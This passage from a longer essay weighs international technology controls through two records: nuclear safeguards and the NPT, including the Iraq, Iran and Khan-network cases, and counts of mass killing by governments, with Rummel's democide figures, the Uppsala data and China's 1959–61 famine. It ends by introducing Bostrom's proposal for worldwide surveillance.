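Safeguards are mainly bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the operator keeps an account of nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check it against their own measurements:

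missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Nuclear material is simple to account for at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. Inspectors can count them, check the seals and review the camera footage. Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder, because the material has to be measured and no measurement is exact. Suppose a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel, about the design capacity of the one at Rokkasho in Japan, and the standard error of the yearly balance is 1%, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or over 260 kilograms, which is enough for some thirty bombs. Inspectors therefore calculate the balance more than once a year at such plants, and rely heavily on cameras, seals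 and their own instruments.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. Critics say a skilled designer would need less, and the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

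Inspectors also have target times for detecting a diversion, known as timeliness goals: one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for material that still needs enriching. These roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. But the IAEA puts that time at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, so a state that had everything else ready could make the parts before the next scheduled check.

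For two decades the IAEA mainly checked the sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers found that Iraq, a treaty member whose declared sites had passed inspection, had run a large secret weapons programme. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from a Washington think tank, reports that Iraq had a bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and that arms control experts judged it might have been less than a year from a test. That estimate depends on how Iraq would have got the uranium, because its own enrichment plants had produced very little. The 36 kilograms was foreign reactor fuel, which IAEA inspectors had counted correctly, though they had missed nearly everything else. Iraq planned to divert this fuel after invading Kuwait in 1990.

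The IAEA's board responded by requiring inspectors to verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states also report uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research plans. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice or less, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. CSIS counted 133 countries with such an agreement in 2021. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it that year.

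### Who caught the cheats

CSIS names five members that secretly pursued nuclear weapons or the means to make them.

| State | Who first exposed the hidden work | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A defector and post-war inspectors, 1991 | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | IAEA inspectors, 1992 | Left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran | An exile opposition group, 2002 | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, bombing in 2025 and 2026 |
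| Libya | American and British intelligence, 2003 | Surrendered its equipment |
| Syria | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |

North Korea was the only case in which routine inspectors made the first discovery. Samples taken there suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspect sites. North Korea refused, and the agency has not made such a demand against a state's wishes since. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium plant from 1994 to 2002.

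CSIS argues that no state has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. This is true of tested weapons, though American intelligence suspected in the 1990s that North Korea had already separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In Iran, inspectors were much more useful after the first tip. They visited the sites the exiles had named, took samples and, from 2003, wrote a series of detailed reports that gave other governments a shared set of facts.

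### Khan's network and the trade in radioactive material

Three of the five states that cheated shared a supplier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. He first used them for Pakistan's bomb. From about 1987, he and a circle of businessmen in Europe, Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iraq did not take up an offer in 1990, apparently because it suspected a trap.

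American and British intelligence had followed the network for several years before October 2003, when officials seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan's government has always denied authorising the sales, but many analysts doubt this because the army guarded Khan's laboratory. The network had traded for about sixteen years and had at most a handful of customers, all of them governments.

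Private trade in the material itself looks different. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects voluntary reports from 145 states. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives the latest total, 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Only 359 of these, nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and about 68% probably were not. The remaining 24% are undetermined, which the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* defines as cases where governments supplied too little information to decide.

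Most incidents reported to the IAEA involve items such as a hospital's lost radiation source or contaminated metal in a scrapyard. Only 14% involve nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts, and that thieves may want the devices for resale or scrap. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, an increase the IAEA attributes to governments reporting old cases late. Of the 147 incidents reported in 2024, only three probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to IAEA (2025).

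Most seizures of weapons-usable material have involved grams, and none since 1994 has involved kilograms. The database relies on voluntary reports and omits smugglers who were never caught, so it cannot prove that no market exists. Still, no buyer is known to have assembled enough material for a bomb in three decades, which suggests that the market is tiny. The database also covers radioactive material but not machinery, so Khan's centrifuge parts would not have appeared in it.

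### Fewer nuclear-armed states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations. Four countries had the bomb then, and nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

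The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. But dozens of countries have had the money and skill to build a bomb, and few have done so. The cause is disputed. Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that states joined the treaty because they did not want the bomb anyway. If so, membership only shows which states were already willing to go without it.

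Membership figures alone cannot show whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) keeps states from seeking the bomb. Suppose ten of a hundred states want the bomb, and those ten stay out of the treaty along with ten others. Half of the outsiders then seek the bomb and no member does, even though the treaty changed nobody's plans. In real data the problem is worse, because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to join and hide its intentions. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

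In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem by comparing states with a similar interest in acquiring nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

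As CSIS points out, matching can account only for factors that researchers can observe, and governments hide their nuclear ambitions. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and with so few cases, recoding one or two can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unobserved factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their finding. Even so, CSIS suspects that it may be impossible to identify the treaty's effect statistically.

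Individual cases suggest that the treaty had some effect, usually with American help. South Korea ratified it in 1975 under American pressure, while trying to buy a plant to make plutonium. Taiwan, which had also ratified, gave up a secret programme in 1988 after one of its senior nuclear scientists defected and the United States forced it to close a reactor. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the treaty's early success to collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which restrained its own allies. Inspectors helped by supplying evidence, but the United States also had leverage over Taiwan and South Korea because, unlike Iran and North Korea, they depended on it for their defence.

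### Iraq: a war over weapons that did not exist

The treaty has no enforcement body. The IAEA can report a violator to the Security Council, but enforcement then depends on the most powerful states.

In June 1981 Israel, acting alone, bombed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. CSIS lists the raid as an example of enforcement, but it may have made matters worse. Drawing on Iraqi sources and interviews with former officials, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's weapons effort had been tentative before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein's government put far more people and money into a secret programme. This is the best nuclear example of the backfire argument, though the bombing of an inspected reactor drove the work underground, rather than the ban, which had already been in force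 for a decade.

In 2003 the United States and Britain went much further and invaded Iraq. American officials had claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of this, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began thirteen days later. American search teams afterwards confirmed that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

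Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reported deaths, has documented roughly 200,000 civilians killed by violence since the invasion. A household survey by Hagopian and colleagues, published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013, estimated about 460,000 excess deaths up to mid-2011, including an allowance for families that had fled the country. The uncertainty interval for the main part of that estimate ran from 48,000 to 751,000. An earlier survey in *The Lancet* estimated 655,000 by mid-2006, a figure many statisticians reject.

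How much of this harm to attribute to arms control is debatable, because the war had other motives and militias and insurgents did much of the killing. But weapons were the main public justification for the war, and even the count of documented deaths is comparable with the toll at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, usually put at 110,000 to 210,000. Sanctions before the war also hurt ordinary Iraqis, though later surveys did not find the rise in child deaths implied by the often-repeated claim that sanctions killed 500,000 children. That claim rested on survey data that Saddam's government had manipulated.

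### Iran: bombed plants and missing uranium

Iran, unlike Iraq in 2003, had a large nuclear programme. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235 and accepted unusually close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran later raised enrichment to 60%, close to the 90% usual for weapons, and removed many of the IAEA's cameras.

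By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. American intelligence agencies nevertheless judged in spring 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, and Iran has always denied wanting one.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The twelve-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and around 30 in Israel, according to each country's authorities.

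Inspectors returned for a while to many of the Iranian sites that had not been bombed (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, and in the following quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

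Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the IAEA's November report, which says the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by the time of the report nobody outside Iran had verified the stock for seventeen months.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation reverses cause and effect and blames the victim (Press TV, Iranian state television, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not demand access to the bombed sites until the IAEA condemned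 the attacks (Rahman, 2026, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

Each side is partly right. Iran owes inspectors access under an agreement it signed, and it had been obstructing them for years before the war, but they could still measure its uranium stock until the strikes. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which must have set back Iran's capacity to enrich more. Because of them, inspectors no longer know where the uranium is, and a plant they have never seen remains. In terms of the break-even condition, the strikes shut down a large share of the work and made whatever remains harder to find. Whether they did more good than harm depends on where the uranium is.

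### Fallout and the failed conference of 2026

The five recognised nuclear powers did great harm with bombs that no treaty banned them from having. Between 1945 and 1980 they exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the open air, with a total force nearly 30,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1954 an American test at Bikini in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as planned. Its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

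In 1991 the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated that fallout from atmospheric tests would eventually cause 2.4 million cancer deaths worldwide. The calculation multiplies very small doses by billions of people over many generations. This method relies on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose even at the smallest doses. Nobody can confirm that, and the extra deaths could not be distinguished from other cancer deaths. Thousands of deaths seem very likely, and millions are possible.

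A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Americans, British and Soviets moved their tests underground and kept testing as often as before, but global fallout fell sharply, so in this case displacement made testing much safer. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980. A complete test ban agreed in 1996 has never come into force. According to Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, American officials allege that China held a secret test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". He also declined a Russian offer to keep to the limits of the last treaty on American and Russian arsenals for another year.

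Resentment of the unequal bargain is visible at the conferences that review the NPT about every five years. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without agreement, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was the draft's statement that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected plants had been removed. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

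In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) is more pessimistic about the conference format than about the treaty. Each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional dispute, and Goodman thinks such disputes should not be their focus. No state left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022, so failing to agree on a document may matter less than Viet fears. The attacks on Iran are a more serious problem. Grossi spoke in June of the conflict's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime" (IAEA, 2026).

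### Which objections hold up

The nuclear evidence counts against the claim that a ban drives work into more dangerous hiding places. Secrecy made bomb-building slower and more expensive, because a government that hides its programme must buy through smugglers, scatter its workshops and avoid large tests. Iraq spent about a decade and a great deal of money without producing a bomb. The recognised powers' open programmes were far more dangerous, with around 70,000 warheads at their peak in the mid-1980s. The NPT has limited the number of nuclear-armed states much more effectively than the number of weapons.

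Reynolds's warning that a few rogue projects could undo an otherwise effective ban is only partly right. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now has perhaps 50 warheads, which makes it nearly impossible to coerce. But it has no monopoly, because the treaty left five other states armed, and their weapons help deter it. A ban on all nuclear weapons would remove that deterrent, which is one reason the nuclear powers give for keeping theirs.

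The objection about the enforcer needs more adjustment. IAEA safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year and do not monitor private citizens. The great harm came from powerful states that enforced the ban on their own authority, and in 2003 they did so against the inspectors' findings. Baruch wanted to prevent such selective enforcement by giving the job to the United Nations, without a veto. But a UN force able to disarm the Soviet Union or the United States would have needed the kind of power von Neumann thought unattainable.

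Enforcement by war can also increase demand for nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapons programme when the United States invaded Iraq. Gaddafi gave up his, and eight years later rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO bombers. North Korean officials cite both cases as reasons to keep their weapons.

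## Mass killing and famine caused by governments

The objection to a powerful enforcer rests on the record of mass killing by governments. The economist Alex Tabarrok, for example, cites this record to argue against worldwide surveillance. The argument depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that states have killed more people than private groups have, that unchecked power makes killing likely, and that controls on technology create unchecked power.

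The figures usually come from R. J. Rummel, who spent decades at the University of Hawaii adding up the deaths that governments caused.

### What Rummel counted

In *Definition of Democide*, Rummel proposed the term democide to mean for governments what murder means for individuals. He considered genocide too narrow a term because the UN convention of 1948 limits it to attempts to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, which leaves out people whom a government kills for their politics or to fill a quota.

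The killing has to be intentional, but intention includes reckless disregard for life, as in the law of murder. Democide therefore covers prisoners who die of hunger and overwork in labour camps, and famine victims if the authorities withhold aid or knowingly make the famine worse. It also covers deaths from the indiscriminate bombing of cities, including Hiroshima, and from the hunger that Britain's blockade caused in Germany during and after the First World War. A rebel or warlord army counts as a government in territory it has conquered. Rummel excluded deaths in battle, executions for crimes such as murder or treason (unless the state invented the charge), and civilians who die when an army attacks a military target.

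There is a good case for defining democide broadly. Harff, a political scientist who has compiled her own lists of genocides, points out that the Nazis killed about 5.5 million people for their ethnic, racial, religious or national identity, and millions of others. A strict count of genocide can miss the Soviet prisoners of war whom the Nazis starved. But a democide total will always be much larger than a genocide total, and people who quote it often do not mention the difference.

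### How he reached 170 million, then 262 million

Few murderous governments keep honest records, so Rummel collected more than 8,100 estimates by other people, covering 219 regimes and groups. He divided each regime's killing into campaigns, camps and massacres, and looked for a low, middle and high figure for each. Where sources disagreed, he kept the lowest low figure and the highest high figure, and usually averaged the middle ones. Rummel illustrates this in *Estimating Democide* with one year's deaths in Chinese labour camps.

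| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of estimates | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,600,000 |
| Second set | 850,000 | 2,500,000 | 3,500,000 |
| Combined | 850,000 | 2,250,000 | 4,600,000 |

When he had only a high figure, he halved it to get the low one, and when he had only a low figure, he doubled it to get the high one. He then added up the separate estimates, assuming that exaggerations and underestimates would tend to cancel out.

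*20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of R. J. Rummel's 1994 book *Death by Government*, estimates that governments killed almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, and conceivably as many as 360 million. The lower figure is his middle estimate, and it is more than four times his count of soldiers killed in all the wars of those years. Three regimes account for 70% of it: the Soviet Union (62 million), communist China (35 million) and Nazi Germany (21 million).

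Extending Rummel's count of people killed by governments to 1999 brought it to 174 million. In late 2005 he raised it to 262 million, an increase of about half, in two emails sent twelve days apart. Rummel explains both changes in *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (2005). One change was to include China's famine of 1959 to 1961. He had left it out because he believed that officials had misled Mao Zedong about the famine and that Mao changed course once he knew. A new biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday persuaded Rummel that Mao had known from the beginning and did not care, so he added their figure of 38 million deaths.

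The other 50 million came from Europe's colonies, for which he had previously counted 870,000. Reading about the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, convinced him that this figure was far too low. He put the Congo's toll at 10 million and raised the total for all colonies to match his new view of them.

Both additions are doubtful. The China scholar Andrew Nathan reviewed the biography in the *London Review of Books* that November and complained that readers could not check many of its most striking sources. The Congo had no proper census until the 1920s. Leopold's rule there also began in 1885, so part of the death toll falls outside the century Rummel was counting.

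### Errors that do not cancel

Rummel listed Tito's communist Yugoslavia among fifteen regimes that had each killed a million people or more. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked that case and concluded that the underlying estimates were largely hearsay and unscholarly claims, many from highly biased authors. Dulić compared Rummel's middle estimates with demographic research and found them much too high. They also contradicted Rummel's own data on how many people Yugoslavia had lost.

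Dulić also disputed the assumption that errors in different estimates cancel out, an objection that applies well beyond Yugoslavia. Suppose a massacre killed 10,000 people, and one source puts the toll ten times too high and another ten times too low. The average of 100,000 and 1,000 is 50,500, about five times the true toll. Averaging widely scattered guesses tends to push the result up because an estimate cannot fall below zero, but a hostile exile can exaggerate it without limit. Adding more sources does not correct the error if most of them are biased in the same direction.

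Rummel replied, and Dulić answered that Rummel had avoided the main issue, the quality of his sources. Dulić's *A Reply to Rummel* leaves open whether better data would change the overall results. Harff had similarly complained in 1996 that Rummel almost always chose numbers near the highest guesses. She has since become more sympathetic, because nobody can compile reliable figures for 190 countries and Rummel at least published his ranges.

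The Soviet Union matters more than Yugoslavia because it accounts for over a third of the original total. Rummel thought the labour camps had killed almost 40 million people. After the Soviet archives opened, historians found records of about 1.6 million deaths in the main camp system between 1930 and 1953. The records are incomplete, partly because camps released dying prisoners, but hardly anyone now thinks they omit more than 30 million deaths. In 2011 the historian Timothy Snyder estimated in the *New York Review of Books* that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians and prisoners, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. He put the Nazi toll at about 12 million, also including foreseeable deaths.

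Snyder's two figures add up to 21 million deaths, roughly a third of the number Rummel attributed to Hitler and Stalin together. That is still far more than any private group has killed. The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, and Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attacks killed 23.

### Killing since 1989, by governments and by armed groups

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, takes almost the opposite approach to Rummel. Its researchers build their totals from individual incidents in news reports and other sources. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines "one-sided violence" as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or an organised group, with at least 25 deaths in a year. When reports conflict and none seems more reliable, the researchers normally use the lower number.

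The definition leaves out deaths from famine and disease, and people whom a government kills in custody. It would therefore exclude most of the roughly 680,000 people whom Stalin's police shot in 1937 and 1938, because they were prisoners. Political scientists Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr used intermediate criteria in their 1988 list of genocides and political mass murders since the Second World War. Rummel complained that their upper total of 16 million was less than half the number he attributed to communist China alone.

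| Count | Period | What it includes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel, original | 1900–1987 | Democide | almost 170 million |
| Rummel, revised | 1900–1999 | Democide, with Mao's famine and a larger colonial toll | 262 million |
| Harff and Gurr | 1945 to the 1980s | Genocide and political mass murder | up to 16 million |
| Snyder | Hitler's and Stalin's rule | Deliberate killing and foreseeable deaths | about 21 million |
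| Uppsala | 1989–2025 | Armed attacks on civilians by governments and groups | about 1.3 million |

The Uppsala total comes from Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024, updated to include 2025). Rwanda alone had about 800,000 conflict deaths, most of them in the 1994 genocide, when government troops and paramilitaries (UCDP) systematically killed Tutsi and moderate Hutu civilians for a hundred days. That leaves roughly half a million deaths from one-sided violence everywhere else in 37 years. Governments therefore almost certainly killed more civilians than non-state groups did over the whole period, but the Rwandan genocide accounts for the difference.

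In most recent years armed groups have killed more.

| Year | Deaths from one-sided violence | By governments | Governments' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | just over 5,000 | just under 900 | about 18% |
| 2020 | almost 7,700 | over 3,000 | about 40% |
| 2025 | almost 76,500 | almost 5,900 | about 8% |

Pettersson, Davies and colleagues attribute the jump in 2020 mainly to Ethiopian and Eritrean troops, who massacred civilians in Ethiopia's Tigray region (*Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria*). The Islamic State group still killed more people that year than any other single actor, at least 2,400.

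The total for 2025 is the highest since 1994 and more than five times that of 2024. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) attributes most of the rise to massacres in El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, after a paramilitary alliance captured the city. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, gives the figure for governments and identifies violence after Tanzania's election as a notable part of it.

The El Fasher killings can support either side of the argument about whether states or non-state groups kill more, depending on how the killers are classified. The Rapid Support Forces, which lead the alliance labelled "non-state", grew out of militias that the Sudanese government had armed. The government made them an official force in 2013, and they turned against the army in 2023. In 2025 the alliance proclaimed its own government. Rummel would probably have counted the killings as democide, since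 his definition includes warlord armies that rule conquered territory.

The Uppsala figures for one-sided violence also omit most civilians who die under bombardment, because the researchers count these as battle deaths. Syria's former government did much of its killing by bombardment. Humanity & Inclusion's *New report* (2026) attributes to state armed forces 85% of the incidents in which explosive weapons harmed civilians in 2025. These weapons killed at least 22,600 civilians that year. The 85% refers to incidents, not deaths, but it suggests that governments did far more harm in 2025 than their 8% share of one-sided killing implies.

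On any reasonable count, states killed the most people in the twentieth century, but this is less clear for a typical recent year. The record is also a weaker guide to the future than it seems, since states killed more people partly because only they had armies, camps and control of the food supply. Small groups did not yet have the technologies that Joy feared, so the record cannot show that he was wrong.

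### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

The largest item in Rummel's revision was the famine of the Great Leap Forward, in which killing was probably not the aim. Mao launched the campaign in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. The government moved peasants into communes, took over their land and livestock, and put many of them to work making steel. Grain output fell, and people starved across the countryside.

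Estimates of the death toll in China's Great Famine range from 16.5 to 45 million, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). In the early 1980s, the demographer Ansley Coale calculated the lowest figure from official statistics. The historian Frank Dikötter reached the highest in 2010 after working in local party archives. Most of the estimates come from subtracting the deaths expected in normal years from the deaths that occurred, and both numbers are uncertain. Many deaths in the countryside went unreported. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate by about 2 million deaths over three years.

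A bad harvest does not explain a famine on this scale. In an earlier draft of their study, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) estimated that food production in 1959 was 13% lower than the year before, but still almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. Their final study also examined how much food was left in the countryside after the state took its share. The average amount per person was still too high for a severe famine, so many rural people must have had far less than the average.

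Meng and colleagues compared food production per person with death rates across regions and years. Regions that grew more food had lower mortality in normal years but higher mortality during the famine. Because officials had reasons to falsify the figures, the economists also used evidence that would have been hard to fake, such as how many people born in each year were still alive at the 1990 census. In places where many infants and young children had died, the census counted unusually few people born during or shortly before the famine.

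They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It fixed each region's delivery in advance, based on the expected harvest, and took a larger share where it expected more. It aimed to leave peasants everywhere with roughly enough to live on, but could not adjust the deliveries when the actual harvest came in lower.

A simplified version shows why this hurts productive regions most. Let *P* be the expected harvest per person and *R* the ration the planners mean to leave, so the state takes *P* − *R*. If the harvest falls short by a share *s*, peasants grow (1 − *s*)*P* and keep

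(1 − *s*)*P* − (*P* − *R*) = *R* − *sP*.

The larger a region's expected harvest, the less food its people keep. In a hypothetical example, two regions have equal populations, a planned ration of 200 kilograms a year, a survival minimum of 150 kilograms, and harvests 15% below expectations.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
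| Amount the state takes | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 212.5 |
| Amount left | 140 | 162.5 |

People starve in the region that grew more food, even though the two regions together still have about 151 kilograms per person, just enough for everyone. Taking 10 kilograms less from each person there would prevent the deaths.

Meng and colleagues argue that a procurement policy that fixed deliveries and took larger shares from productive regions was necessary to produce the pattern they found, but they do not claim that it caused every death. The state gave the cities priority and raised grain exports from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959. The 1959 exports could have fed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that some provincial leaders took extra grain to improve their chances of promotion.

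News of a bad harvest would have travelled slowly in a planned economy this large under any leader, but Mao made the problem much worse. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials who shared his doubts, which made it dangerous to report a shortage. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines do not occur in democracies with a free press, because newspapers report hunger early and governments fear losing elections. India, which was poorer than it is now and often short of food, has had no famine near this scale since independence.

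Whether the deaths count as democide depends on what Mao knew and when, which historians still dispute. This dispute matters less for the question of control, because the procurement rule could have killed millions even if the planners had wanted everyone to eat. The lesson applies most directly to controls on things people need to live, where a fixed quota is the feature to avoid. The drug treaties avoid fixed quotas for morphine by letting governments raise their estimates of need during the year.

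### How far unchecked power explains the killing

Rummel summed up his theory as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He argued that in a free society, churches, unions, companies, parties and newspapers put competing pressures on the ruling elite, so its members can hardly agree on mass murder or keep it secret. Where one group holds all the power, he argued, a war, a coup or an assassination can be enough to start the killing. By his count, democracies committed about 1% of democide, his term for murder by governments.

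The correlation is strong enough that it would remain even if the totals contained large errors. But most unchecked governments never kill on this scale. Of the more than two hundred regimes Rummel examined, fifteen account for 151 million deaths, nearly nine tenths of his original total. Harff points to Saudi Arabia, one of the most authoritarian states in the world, where executions number in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy, yet military squads there killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while putting down a rebellion in 1989 and 1990.

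Harff calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause". Rummel held a similar view, describing power as a necessary cause that needs a trigger, but they differ on which other factors to look for. The studies that Harff cites link mass killing to sudden changes of regime, to civil wars in which rebels seriously threaten the government, to rule by an ethnic minority, and to ideologies that exclude whole classes of people. She attributes the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology.

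Rummel's treatment of democracies is less convincing. Nearly all the democide he attributes to them happened abroad, mostly through the bombing of cities, and he argued that it was possible because officials lied to the public about what they were doing. That fits some of the British raids on Germany but not Hiroshima, which President Truman announced the same day and which most Americans told pollsters they approved of. A simpler explanation is that elections protect voters, and the people being bombed had no vote in the countries bombing them. This lack of protection for foreigners matters for arms control because they are usually the ones who suffer when a powerful state enforces a treaty.

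### From murderous governments to international inspectors

Rummel's figures do not concern international control of technology. The worst regimes on his list already had armies, secret police and control of the food supply, none of which came from an arms treaty. The IAEA and the OPCW have no troops, cannot arrest anyone and have no record of killing. The closest case is Duterte's drug war, which a national government carried out. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that existing kinds of controls on technology create murderous power.

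It is much less informative about a stronger body. Inspectors are harmless partly because they are weak, and the same weakness let Assad hide his rockets. An authority with its own armed force, able to enter any country against its government's wishes, would be new. It might meet some of the conditions in the studies Harff cites. People who resisted it could look like rebels, and officials who believed that one hidden laboratory might end the human race would find it easy to justify harsh measures against anyone they suspected.

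Such an authority would also be safe from foreign invasion, which ended several murderous regimes. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove out the Khmer Rouge in January 1979, and Tanzanian troops overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda a few months later. In Rwanda, a rebel army that had formed in Uganda stopped the genocide. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than earlier dictatorships because its subjects would have no freer or richer country to compare it with.

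Mass killing has also ended without outside force. In the Soviet Union it fell sharply after Stalin died in 1953, and in China senior party officials forced a retreat from the Great Leap while Mao was still in power. But these changes depended on a leader's death or on colleagues willing to oppose him, and came after millions had died.

The nuclear and chemical treaties avoid this danger by keeping inspection separate from military power. Rival states survive and can restrain one another, but this arrangement also leads to selective enforcement, as in Iraq.

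## The proposal for worldwide surveillance, and the objection that it adds to the danger

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considered how the world could survive a weapon that anybody could make at home, out of inspectors' reach. His answer, worldwide surveillance, goes much further than any existing treaty.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck rather than care, and a technology can't be un-invented once it has been drawn.

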